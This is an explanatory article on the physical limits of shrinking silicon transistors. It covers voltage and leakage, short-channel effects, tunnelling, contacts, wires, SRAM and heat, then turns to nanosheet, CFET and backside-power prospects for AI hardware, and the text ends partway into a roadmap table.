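# The physical limits of silicon transistors and the prospects of carbon nanotubes, graphene and other new materials for AI hardware

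## How does a transistor work, and what did shrinking it achieve?

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. A modern processor contains billions of them on a small piece of silicon, and metal wiring above the transistors connects them into circuits for arithmetic and memory. For about four decades manufacturers improved computers mainly by making transistors smaller, because a smaller transistor cost less, switched faster and used less energy. Chipmakers still fit more transistors onto a chip with each generation, but speed and energy use now improve much more slowly. Meanwhile, AI companies want as much computation as they can get from each unit of electricity. Researchers have therefore looked for materials that might work better than silicon. The candidates include carbon nanotubes (tubes of carbon atoms about a nanometre, or a billionth of a metre, wide), graphene (a flat sheet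 of carbon atoms) and several other crystals only a few atoms thick.

### The parts of a transistor

Nearly all digital chips use field-effect transistors, in which charge flows from a source terminal to a drain terminal through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, sits over the channel, separated from it by a thin insulator that ideally lets no current through. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that acts through the insulator and either draws mobile charge into the channel, so that the transistor conducts, or drives it out. According to Lundstrom (2023), in *Transistors*, the channel in today's logic chips is on the scale of 10 nanometres long, which is roughly fifty silicon atoms.

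The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the channel starts to conduct properly. Below it, the current falls exponentially but never quite reaches zero. Engineers therefore describe a transistor by two currents, the on-current and the off-current. The on-current determines speed, because each transistor has to charge the wires and gates that come after it, and a larger current charges them faster. The off-current leaks through every idle transistor and wastes power.

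A lower threshold voltage gives more on-current for the same supply voltage, but leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls (Borkar and Chien, 2011, *The Future of Microprocessors*). How much it grows depends on the subthreshold swing, the change in gate voltage needed to change the off-state current tenfold. If the swing is 80 millivolts per decade, lowering the threshold by 80 millivolts makes the transistor leak ten times as much.

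A transistor's performance depends partly on its channel material. The material's band gap is the energy an electron needs to start conducting, about 1.1 electronvolts in silicon. If the material has no gap, the gate cannot turn the current fully off. Carrier mobility measures how readily charge moves through the material under a given electric field, and high mobility helps a transistor deliver a large current at a low voltage. Contact resistance arises where the metal wiring meets the channel. Shortening the channel does not remove this resistance, so in a very small transistor it can exceed the resistance of the channel.

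### Why chips use transistors in pairs

Transistors come in two kinds. An n-type transistor conducts with electrons and turns on when its gate voltage is high. A p-type transistor conducts with holes, which are gaps left by missing electrons that behave like positive charges, and it turns on when its gate voltage is low. Complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) logic combines the two.

The simplest CMOS circuit is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. A p-type transistor connects the output to the supply voltage, an n-type transistor connects it to ground, and the same input drives both gates. A high input turns the n-type transistor on and the p-type transistor off, which pulls the output down to ground. A low input does the opposite. When the input is steady, one of the two transistors is off and blocks the path from supply to ground, so the circuit draws almost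 no power except when it switches. Any material that replaces silicon throughout a logic chip therefore has to make good transistors of both types.

Changing state does cost energy. The wires and gates attached to an output act as a capacitor, and each cycle of charging and discharging a capacitance C at a voltage V uses up an energy of C × V². Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues (2025), in *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*, give the resulting power in its standard form:

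P = activity × C × V² × f

Here f is the clock frequency, and the activity factor is the share of clock cycles in which the capacitance charges and discharges. Leakage adds to this power. Because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, lowering the supply from 1.0 to 0.7 volts cuts that energy roughly in half with no other change to the circuit.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

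Moore's law concerns only the number of components on a chip, though people often use the name for the whole history of improving chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) observed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling about every year. That number was about 50 in 1965, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reviewed the record and expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

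He based this on the sources of the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer device and circuit design that wasted less of the surface. He thought such design improvements could add perhaps another factor of four. So even in its best years, Moore's law depended on more than shrinking.

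A different rule describes how shrinking affects speed and power. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) proposed a way to make a transistor smaller without spoiling its behaviour. They divided the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the gate insulator, by the same factor κ, and multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurity atoms that give the silicon its electrical character. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the device stays the same.

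The rest follows by arithmetic. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by κ²/κ = κ. The current also falls by κ. The time to charge the next circuit is C × V / I, which comes to (1/κ × 1/κ) / (1/κ) = 1/κ, and the clock can run κ times faster. National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical factor for one generation:

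| Quantity | Multiplied by | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Supply voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency | κ | 1.4 |
| Energy per switching event (C × V²) | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor (C × V² × f) | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit area | κ² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, without giving off more heat.

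Dennard's group tested scaling with κ = 5, comparing transistors whose gate insulators were 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When they plotted the smaller device's currents and voltages on a scale five times finer, its curves looked much like those of the larger one, although they attributed the exact match in current partly to luck. The threshold voltage fell by a factor of five, as predicted. The subthreshold swing did not scale. It was the same in both devices because it depends on temperature, not size. In 1974 this worried mainly designers of memory chips.

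The industry also did not follow the recipe closely. According to the National Research Council, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s while transistors kept shrinking. Voltage then fell to about 1.2 volts around 2005, but *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, an essay by Intel transistor engineers, describes how the race for clock speed had reduced dimensions faster than voltage. Power per unit area rose throughout this period.

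### What happened when the voltage stopped falling

By about 2005, leakage made further large cuts in voltage impractical, for reasons the next section explains. If the voltage stays fixed and the other quantities in the table scale as before, power per unit area rises by a factor of κ² × 1/κ × κ = κ², which means it doubles every generation. Even if designers also keep the clock speed constant, power per unit area still rises by 40%.

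Chipmakers largely stopped raising clock speeds. The date given for the end of Dennard scaling depends on what one counts. The Intel engineers place the barrier at 2005, when clocks had reached 3 gigahertz, while The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) puts the halt at 2007. Hennessy's *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)* (2019) gave 4 gigahertz as the top of the range. Switching energy kept falling, but more slowly. The trend lines in The Shape of Code's data correspond to a fall of about 40% a year before the slowdown and about 20% a year after it.

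Transistor counts kept growing, but designers did not have enough power to run all the transistors at full speed. They first used the additional transistors to put more processor cores on each chip, up to 32 by Hennessy's count. Extra cores help only when software can divide its work among them, and they do not reduce the energy each operation uses.

Borkar and Chien cite cases in which a circuit hardwired for one kind of computation used 50 to 500 times less energy than a general-purpose design. They explain that such specialised circuits had been slow to spread because programmers who adapted software to them could expect ordinary processors to catch up soon afterwards. Once ordinary processors stopped improving so fast, the effort became more worthwhile. AI accelerators are the largest result of that change.

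### Node names and real dimensions

Chipmakers call each manufacturing generation a node and name it after a length, such as 7 nanometres or, more recently, N2 for a "2-nanometre" process. The journalist Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that until the mid-1990s this number was both the gate length and half the spacing between neighbouring metal wires, which were about the same. The two lengths then diverged, and node names stopped matching gate lengths. The 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates, while Intel's 22-nanometre node of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates. Marketing was partly responsible, as companies switched to whichever definition gave the smaller figure, according to EDACafe's 2020 summary of the industry's own roadmap. By the 7-nanometre generation, nothing on the chip was that small, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor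 Technology*.

Contacted gate pitch and cell height are more useful measurements. Contacted gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, including the metal contact between them. Cell height comes from the way designers assemble chips out of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks for simple logic functions. Cells in a given library have the same height and line up in rows, so more complicated functions take wider cells. *The near-term logic technology roadmap*, from the Belgian chip research institute Imec, defines cell height as the number of metal wiring tracks that cross the cell times the spacing between them. Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives the basic unit of area from which the chip is built, which is a fair indication of how densely a process can pack logic.

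For the 2-nanometre generation, Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports a gate pitch of around 48 nanometres and a cell height of around 132 nanometres, with six tracks. The tracks are therefore about 22 nanometres apart, eleven times the figure in the generation's name. Intel's competing 18A process has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and cells at least 160 nanometres high. In 2020, the industry roadmap that Samuel Moore quotes also listed a gate pitch of 48 nanometres for the coming 5-nanometre chips. These are roadmap figures, not measurements of finished chips, but they show no reduction in gate pitch between the 5-nanometre and 2-nanometre generations. The gains in density had to come largely from shorter cells.

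### What an AI accelerator does with its transistors

A neural network consists largely of layers that multiply a list of input numbers by a table of stored numbers, called weights. To produce one output, the chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds the product to a running total. This step is called a multiply-accumulate operation, and an accelerator is designed mainly to do many of them at once. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which entered service in 2015, had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units in a square grid.

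Arithmetic uses only part of a chip's energy, because the inputs and weights also have to be moved to the units that do it. In Borkar and Chien's example, a desktop processor doing 3 trillion operations a second, with three 64-bit numbers to move for each, must move 576 trillion bits a second. If moving a bit one millimetre takes 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), moving each number just that far takes almost 58 watts, when the whole chip was limited to about 65. Smaller transistors do little to reduce this. They don't speed up the wires either, since Dennard's group had already noted that when a wire shrinks in proportion, its resistance rises as fast as its capacitance falls. Accelerators save energy by using each number many times once it has arrived, and by working with shorter numbers, often 8 or 16 bits long.

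The usual measure of the resulting energy efficiency is FLOP per joule. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, so a multiply-accumulate counts as two. A watt is a joule per second, so dividing a chip's FLOP per second by its power in watts gives its FLOP per joule. For example, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws 1,000 watts achieves 10¹² FLOP per joule. Comparisons between chips are fair only when they use numbers of the same length, because shorter numbers take less energy to multiply and move. In Borkar and Chien's example, moving the data uses about 19 picojoules per operation, which would limit the chip to about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule even if the arithmetic used no energy.

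## Which physical limits slow the shrinking of silicon transistors?

Supply voltages stopped falling around 2005 because even the smallest transistor needs a certain voltage to turn off at room temperature. A short channel also has to be thin, but very thin silicon conducts poorly, and electrons can tunnel through a channel only a few nanometres long. The parts around the channel, such as the contacts, wires and memory cells, have their own limits, and a chip can give off only so much heat.

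### The voltage needed to turn a transistor off

When an n-type transistor is off, there is an energy barrier in its channel. Electrons in the source have to get over this barrier to reach the drain, and the gate voltage controls its height. Some electrons always manage it, because heat gives them a range of energies. According to the Boltzmann distribution, the share with enough energy to cross a barrier of height E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. A voltage V on the gate lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron. Below threshold, the current therefore grows at best as

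I ∝ exp(qV/kT)

To increase the current tenfold, the exponent has to grow by ln(10), which is about 2.3. The gate voltage needed for this is the subthreshold swing:

S = ln(10) × kT/q

At 300 kelvin, kT/q is 25.9 millivolts, so the swing is about 60 millivolts per decade. Frank and Edwards (2023) derive the limit in the same way in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*.

In a real transistor the swing is larger, because the gate does not fully control the channel. Bharadwaj and colleagues account for this by multiplying the formula by (1 + C_dep/C_ox), where C_ox is the capacitance between the gate and the channel and C_dep is the capacitance between the channel and the silicon beneath it. This factor can approach one but not fall below it. They list 65 to 70 millivolts per decade as the best measured result for silicon transistors with gates on three sides, so better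 gate control can reduce the swing only slightly further.

Making the on-current 100,000 times the off-current, a difference of five decades, takes at least 5 × 60 millivolts, or 0.3 volts. Practical supply voltages have to be well above this because the current grows much more slowly than exponentially once the transistor passes its threshold, and because billions of transistors are never exactly alike. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts would allow a lower supply voltage, but it would increase leakage 46-fold even at the ideal swing of 60 millivolts per decade.

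The limit depends only on temperature. At 85 °C, which is realistic for a busy chip, it rises to 71 millivolts per decade. Cooling with liquid nitrogen would lower it to about 15, but the refrigeration also uses energy.

Since the formula contains no property of silicon, a carbon nanotube transistor that works by the same principle has the same limit. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, by Intel engineers, calls for a transistor that runs below 0.3 volts and says it would need a different principle. One of the paper's candidates has a ferroelectric gate insulator, which can amplify the effect of the gate voltage. Another, the tunnel transistor, switches by controlling tunnelling, but its on-currents have always been low. Both are still in research.

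### Why a short channel has to be thin

In a long transistor, the gate alone sets the height of the barrier. In a short one, the drain is close enough that its electric field also lowers the barrier. Engineers call this drain-induced barrier lowering and measure it as the threshold voltage lost per volt on the drain. At 100 millivolts per volt, a drain at 0.7 volts lowers the threshold by 70 millivolts, which increases leakage about 15-fold. The swing also gets worse. Both are called short-channel effects.

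How far the drain's influence reaches depends on the electrostatic scaling length, λ. For a flat transistor, *Electronic transport and device prospects of monolayer molybdenum disulphide* (2014) gives it as

λ = √(ε_s × t_s × t_ox / ε_ox)

Here t_s and t_ox are the thicknesses of the semiconductor and the gate insulator, and ε_s and ε_ox are their dielectric constants, which measure how strongly each material responds to an electric field. The drain's influence decays roughly exponentially over the length λ. The channel typically has to be four to five times as long as λ to behave like a long channel.

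Silicon's dielectric constant is three times that of silicon dioxide, the traditional gate insulator. With an insulator 1 nanometre thick, the formula gives:

| Silicon thickness (nm) | λ (nm) | Shortest good gate (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 22–27 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 15–19 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 12–15 |
| 1.6 | 2.2 | 9–11 |

Because of the square root, halving the gate length requires silicon a quarter as thick unless the insulator also gets thinner. A second gate on the other side of the channel reduces λ by a factor of about 1.4. The shortest gate that works well with 5-nanometre silicon is then 11 to 14 nanometres long. That agrees with the 2-nanometre process IBM announced in 2021, for which Frank and Edwards list a gate length of 12 nanometres and silicon sheets 5 to 7 nanometres thick.

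Older transistors had a single gate on the surface of a thick piece of silicon, so the drain's field could reach the barrier from below. SemiWiki puts the practical limit of this design at a gate length of about 30 nanometres. Manufacturers had long held back the drain's field by adding more impurity atoms to the channel. But according to *Transistor Advances*, these atoms scatter electrons, which reduces mobility, and increase leakage at the source and drain. The industry therefore changed the shape of the channel, first to a thin upright fin and then to nanosheets.

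The simple formula becomes unreliable for the thinnest channels. *Scaling Theory of Two-Dimensional Field Effect Transistors* (2021) finds that the drain's field then reaches the barrier mainly through the gate insulator rather than the semiconductor. An insulator with a higher dielectric constant strengthens the influence of the gate and the drain equally, so it no longer suppresses short-channel effects. Suppressing them requires a physically thinner insulator or a longer channel.

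Intel's measurements also show that thinning the silicon eventually brings little further benefit. At the 2024 International Electron Devices Meeting, its researchers presented nanosheet transistors with silicon between 10 and 1.5 nanometres thick. Semiconductor Digest reports that at a gate length of 18 nanometres, thinner silicon reduced barrier lowering, but going below 4 nanometres improved it very little.

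### What goes wrong in very thin silicon

Silicon does not naturally form sheets a few atoms thick, so manufacturers have to cut or grow a thin layer from an ordinary crystal. The layer's surfaces are never perfectly flat, and this roughness slows electrons much more in a thin channel than in a thick one, because an electron's energy depends on the space available to it.

An electron confined to a sheet of thickness t has a minimum energy of about h²/(8mt²), where h is Planck's constant and m is the electron's effective mass in the thickness direction. The effective mass accounts for the electron accelerating differently in a crystal than in empty space. The minimum energy is higher where the sheet is thinner, so small variations in thickness create bumps and dips in energy along the channel. *A Theoretical Investigation of Surface Roughness Scattering in Silicon Nanowire Transistors* identifies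 fluctuations in the gate insulator's thickness as a second source of bumps.

The effect grows quickly as the sheet gets thinner. The energy is proportional to 1/t², so the change caused by a step of fixed size is proportional to 1/t³. Scattering depends on the square of that change. In the simplest theory, the roughness-limited mobility therefore falls with the sixth power of the thickness, and halving the thickness reduces it by a factor of 64.

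Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, calculated how the band gap of a very thin silicon sheet depends on its thickness. They found a gap of 1.52 electronvolts in a sheet three crystal cells thick (1.6 nanometres) and 1.40 in one four cells thick (Mansoori, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Electron transport in a 1.6 nm-thick double-gated (100) silicon nanosheet*). Each cell contains four atomic layers, so one layer changes the gap by about 0.03 electronvolts on average, slightly more than the thermal energy kT at room temperature. Two transistors whose sheets differ by a single layer will therefore have noticeably different threshold voltages and leakage.

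Even a perfectly smooth sheet would lose mobility, because electrons also scatter off phonons, the vibrations of the crystal, and a thin sheet confines both the electrons and the vibrations. Mansoori and colleagues left roughness out of their model and still found a much lower mobility than the usual simplified treatment of the vibrations gives. The electrons' top speed in a strong field was also well below that of electrons in ordinary silicon. Vibrations in the gate insulator, which engineers had suspected of slowing electrons further, reduced mobility only slightly.

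In Intel's experiments, surface roughness reduced mobility only when the silicon was thinner than 3 nanometres. Semiconductor Digest calls 3 nanometres a practical limit for this kind of transistor, although Intel made working devices about half as thick. Barrier lowering had almost stopped improving at 4 nanometres, so thinner silicon would reduce mobility while improving control very little.

### Tunnelling from source to drain

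So far, electrons have had to go over the barrier. Quantum mechanics also lets them pass through it, with a probability that depends exponentially on its width. The Wentzel–Kramers–Brillouin (WKB) approximation estimates this probability as

T ≈ exp(−(2/ħ) ∫ √(2m*(U(x) − E)) dx)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, m* is the effective mass along the channel, U(x) is the height of the barrier at position x, and E is the electron's energy. The integral runs over the length of the channel. If the barrier is flat and L is the channel length, this simplifies to

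T ≈ exp(−2L × √(2m*(U − E)) / ħ)

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate the formula for silicon with a barrier 0.5 electronvolts above the electron's energy and an effective mass of 0.19 times that of a free electron. With those values the exponent is −3.16 for every nanometre of channel:

| Channel length (nm) | Exponent | Tunnelling probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −31.6 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 5 | −15.8 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
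| 3 | −9.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each nanometre cut from the channel length makes tunnelling about 24 times as likely. The Boltzmann factor for climbing over the same 0.5 eV barrier at room temperature is exp(−0.5/0.0259), or about 4 × 10⁻⁹. On these numbers, tunnelling exceeds thermal leakage when the channel is shorter than about 6 nanometres.

This illustration simplifies a real device, in which the barrier has sloping sides, its height changes with the gate voltage, and the leakage current depends on how many electrons arrive at each energy. More detailed simulations nevertheless give a similar length. In *Engineering Nanowire n-MOSFETs at Lg < 8 nm*, Mehrotra, Kim and colleagues (2013) simulated wires 3.8 nanometres thick, atom by atom, with gates 7, 5 and 3 nanometres long. They conclude that tunnelling becomes a major limit at gate lengths below 8 nanometres.

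Their results also separate tunnelling from poor gate control. When only the electrons that went over the barrier are counted, the swing was about 62 millivolts per decade at 7 nanometres and 75 at 3 nanometres, so the gate still worked well. With tunnelling included, the swing was much worse in wires where the electrons had a low effective mass, and no improvement to the gate can fix this.

Electrons with a low effective mass move faster, which is usually an advantage, but at these lengths they also tunnel more easily. In the simple formula with a 5-nanometre channel, an effective mass of 0.075, the value for indium arsenide in these simulations, raises the tunnelling probability to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Mehrotra and colleagues found that indium arsenide, then a leading candidate to replace silicon, performed worse than compressed silicon, in which compression makes the electrons heavier. Compressed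 silicon with a 3-nanometre gate still had an on-current more than 10,000 times its off-current at 0.5 volts. The heavier electrons were slower, so the best choice depended on the gate length. A high mobility measured in a long piece of a new material therefore does not guarantee a good 5-nanometre transistor.

Commercial chips have not reached this range. When Mehrotra and colleagues wrote, the industry expected in its roadmap that gates would be shorter than 8 nanometres within ten years, but IBM's 2021 design had 12-nanometre gates. Intel's 2024 laboratory devices included working silicon transistors with 6-nanometre gates.

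### The gate insulator and the contacts

Electrons can also tunnel through the gate insulator, and this became a problem much earlier. Manufacturers had thinned the insulator with every generation to keep the gate in control of the channel. According to *Transistor Advances*, Intel's silicon dioxide layer was only 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five atomic layers, by the 90- and 65-nanometre generations. Current leaked through it even when the transistor was idle.

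Chipmakers reduced tunnelling through the gate insulator by changing its material. The transistor depends on the gate's capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. Hafnium dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 20, compared with 3.9 for silicon dioxide, so a layer five times as thick gives the same capacitance with far less tunnelling. Intel introduced such "high-k" insulators in 2007.

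Hafnium dioxide did not fully remove the limit, because a thin film of silicon dioxide remains between it and the silicon. The structure that Mansoori and colleagues modelled has 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide and 1.2 of hafnium dioxide. Together they are electrically equivalent to about 0.8 nanometres of silicon dioxide, most of which comes from the thin film. Very short gates also leave little room for the layers above the channel. Gianfagna (2024), in *Intel Presents the Final Frontier of Transistor Architecture at IEDM*, reports that Intel could not fit its usual stack of threshold-setting layers into the 6-nanometre device and had to set the threshold through the choice of gate metal.

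Contacts now limit density more directly. The contacted gate pitch is the sum of the gate length, the width of one contact and two spacers, which are the insulating walls between gate and contact. *Transistor Advances* gives these dimensions for four generations of TSMC's technology:

| Node | Gate pitch (nm) | Gate length (nm) | Each spacer (nm) | Contact width (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 90 | 30 | 18 | 24 |
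| 10 nm | 66 | 23 | 12.5 | 18 |
| 7 nm | 54 | 21 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 nm | 51 | 19 | 9.5 | 13 |

A contact's resistance is inversely proportional to its area, so cutting the width from 24 to 13 nanometres nearly doubles the resistance unless engineers improve the junction between metal and silicon. Thinner spacers increase the capacitance between gate and contact, and the circuit has to charge that capacitance every time it switches. SemiWiki concludes that neither contact width nor spacer thickness can shrink much further.

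A shorter gate saves little area if the contacts and spacers stay the same size. The gate of Intel's short-gate transistor was 13 nanometres shorter than the one in TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but its pitch was 45 nanometres, only 6 nanometres smaller. However, it was a research device, and Intel may not have tried to make the pitch as small as possible.

An early white paper for the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the industry's current roadmap, predicted that channel length would level off at around 12 nanometres and that room for contacts would run out after 2024, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. The forecast was accurate for gate pitch, which was 51 nanometres in TSMC's 5-nanometre process and is still about 48 nanometres for the 2-nanometre generation in Imec's roadmap. Chips still kept getting denser, mainly because their cells became shorter.

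### Wires and memory cells

A wire's resistance is its resistivity times its length divided by its cross-section, so halving both the width and the height of a wire quadruples the resistance of each millimetre. Resistivity also rises in very thin copper wires because electrons keep hitting the sides. An electron in copper normally travels about 40 nanometres between collisions, but the narrowest wires in a 2-nanometre process can be only about 11 nanometres wide, half their spacing of about 22 nanometres. The copper also needs a lining to stop it from spreading into the insulator, which leaves less room for copper in the narrow trench.

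In 2013, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the predecessor of today's roadmap, listed copper's resistivity and the difficulty of making such wires among the reasons wire spacing was shrinking more slowly (ITRS). Wires also add capacitance, which in many fast circuits can exceed that of all the transistors, according to *Transistor Advances*. Even a perfect transistor would remove only part of the delay and switching energy in such circuits.

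Static memory (SRAM) has almost stopped shrinking. Processors use it for data they need immediately, and AI accelerators use it to hold weights and inputs close to the arithmetic units. A standard cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four form two inverters that keep each other's output steady, and two connect the cell to the wires that read and write it. The transistors have to stay well matched, or the cell may lose its bit when the chip reads it. Designers already use nearly the smallest transistors available, so random differences between them matter more in SRAM than in ordinary logic.

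TSMC's dense SRAM cell occupied 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre generation. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported the same size for N3E, a version of the 3-nanometre generation, and TSMC's *Memory* gives the same figure for N2. *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) also reports this size for the dense cell in Intel's competing 18A process.

TSMC raised N2's memory density by about 10%, to 38.1 million bits per square millimetre. LaPedus attributes the gain to the memory's layout. Nanosheet transistors leak less relative to their on-current, so TSMC could attach 512 cells to one shared wire instead of 256 and needed fewer supporting circuits. Cells of 0.021 square micrometres with nothing between them would give about 48 million bits per square millimetre. The cells therefore already fill 80% of the area, and better layout can raise density by at most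 another 25% at this cell size.

SemiWiki examined ten chips of the 7- and 5-nanometre generations and found that logic took up slightly less than half of the area and memory slightly less than a third. Most of the rest was circuits for communication and analogue signals, which also shrink slowly. If a new process doubled the density of logic and changed nothing else, such a chip would still take up about three quarters of its original area.

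### Heat per unit area

Making transistors smaller helps little if the chip cannot use them without overheating. Frank and Edwards calculate from the industry's 2022 roadmap that operations per second in a given area could grow about 14.6-fold by 2037, but energy efficiency only doubles in that roadmap. Getting the full increase would therefore require about eight times as much power from the same area. For a 700-watt AI chip, that would mean 5,600 watts.

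The alternative is to keep the power constant by slowing the chip down. In one example, a processor running at 3.18 gigahertz would have to drop to 440 megahertz. Its computing power per unit area would then only double, as would its efficiency.

Some ways of saving space make cooling harder. Future chips will receive their power through wires on the back of the wafer, which frees room for signals on the front but makes it harder for heat to spread sideways. Imec estimates that this could raise temperatures by about 14 °C. Myers, Ryckaert and colleagues (2026) simulated an 80-core server chip that combined this wiring with memory stacked on the logic, and found a temperature increase of about 20 °C. Higher temperatures also increase leakage, which produces more heat.

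### Which limits matter most today

Heat and supply voltage are the most important limits, and they already restrict every advanced chip. They are really one problem, since lowering the voltage would be the most effective way to reduce heat. Contacts, wires and memory cells come next. They do not prevent a chip from working, but gate pitch and memory cells have barely shrunk since the 5-nanometre generation.

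The thickness of the silicon is a nearer limit than tunnelling from source to drain. IBM's silicon sheets are 5 to 7 nanometres thick, about twice the 3 nanometres at which Intel saw mobility fall. Tunnelling will probably be the last limit to matter, because it becomes a problem only when gates are shorter than about 8 nanometres, and manufacturers have little reason to make gates that short while contacts and spacers take up most of the pitch. Gate leakage was an urgent problem twenty years ago and is now under control, though it still prevents manufacturers from making the insulator much thinner.

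A new channel material would help most with the lowest-ranked limits. A naturally thin and smooth material could avoid silicon's loss of mobility, and one with a suitable effective mass could reduce tunnelling. A new material would not lower the 60-millivolt limit or make copper wires conduct better. It could still save power if it carried enough current at a lower supply voltage and had contacts at least as good as silicon's.

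## How much further can silicon go?

Chipmakers have a plan to keep making silicon logic denser through about 2038. In Imec's 2026 roadmap, density doubles every seven to eight years, compared with every two years in Moore's 1975 forecast. Most of the gain comes from reshaping transistors and stacking them, because the spacing between gates will hardly shrink. Energy per operation should also keep falling, but may do so more slowly once stacking becomes the main source of progress.

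### From fins to nanosheets

In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers its top and both sides. The gate therefore controls nearly all the silicon that the drain's field could pass through. This let manufacturers shorten gates below the roughly 30 nanometres at which flat transistors stopped working well. The fin shape also saved area, because current flows along the fin's sides, so a taller fin carries more current without taking up more of the chip's surface.

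However, the gate cannot reach the bottom of the fin, where it joins the wafer. Designers can also increase a transistor's current only by adding whole fins. As cells became shorter, they had room for only two fins per transistor and eventually one, and going from two to one halves the current.

A nanosheet transistor has several flat sheets of silicon stacked with gaps between them, and the gate surrounds every sheet. To make one, the manufacturer grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the gaps with insulator and metal. Growing a layer to the right thickness is easier than etching a fin to the right width, which matters because small errors in thickness change the threshold voltage.

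The sheets also fit a lot of channel into a small area. Three stacked sheets, each 30 nanometres wide and 5 thick, occupy a strip only 30 nanometres wide, but the gate covers their combined perimeter of 3 × 2 × (30 + 5) = 210 nanometres. Designers can widen the sheets for speed or narrow them to save power.

### Stacking n-type and p-type transistors

In today's cells the n-type and p-type transistors sit side by side, with a gap between them that is hard to shrink. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one type on top of the other, so the gap no longer takes up area. The channels are still nanosheets, so a CFET makes cells smaller without improving the gate's control of the channel.

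Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes two ways to build a CFET. In a monolithic CFET, the manufacturer shapes both transistors in a single sequence of steps, which requires etching and filling a very tall, narrow structure. The steps for a sequential CFET are simpler, but the manufacturer has to do some of them twice and flip the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes the connections hard to line up. Imec expects the monolithic version to reach production sooner.

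The lower transistor is difficult to connect from above, so Imec connects to it from the back of the wafer. Its earlier method left the lower p-type transistors with a high resistance, and only 45% of them worked. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, a leading conference on chip technology, Imec presented a version with an extra insulating layer beneath the source and drain. Resistance fell from 1,753 to 378 ohm-micrometres, the current increased fivefold, and 85% of the lower transistors worked. This is good progress, but a chip needs billions of working transistors, and if failures were independent, a circuit with four of these lower transistors would work only about half the time.

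Heat during manufacturing also makes it harder to set a CFET's threshold voltage. Chips need transistors with several different thresholds, and the gaps between nanosheets are too narrow to set them by varying the thickness of the gate metal. Manufacturers instead add atoms such as lanthanum inside the gate insulator, but the usual method takes more heat than a CFET can tolerate. Imec found a method that uses less heat and lowered the threshold by about 30 millivolts. At the ideal swing of 60 millivolts per decade, that changes leakage by a factor of about three, which is enough to be useful.

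### Power from the back of the wafer

In a conventional chip, the wires that supply power share the layers above the transistors with the wires that carry signals. The voltage drops as power passes through these many thin layers. Designers compensate by raising the supply voltage, which wastes energy everywhere else on the chip.

With backside power delivery, the manufacturer thins the wafer from behind and puts the power wires on the back. These wires can be thicker and shorter, so they lose less voltage, and the front has more room for signal wires. If the smaller losses let designers lower the supply voltage by 5%, switching energy falls by about 10%.

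TSMC's A16 process gives a good idea of how much backside power helps, because it is essentially the N2P process with backside power added, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's forum in Munich. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025) lists A16's advertised gains over N2P as 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power, with 7–10% more density.

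Those gains require extra design work and manufacturing steps, and heat spreads less easily through the thinned wafer. IT之家 reports that A16 mainly benefits large chips that use a lot of power, and that demand for it currently comes only from AI. Nvidia will reportedly be its first customer, and Apple is rumoured to be skipping it.

### Imec's roadmap to 2038

Tom's Hardware reports the dimensions Imec expects for each generation. The last two columns of this table show the footprint, calculated as gate pitch times cell height, and the resulting density relative to N2.

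| Generation | Expected year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Footprint (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | In production since 2025 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
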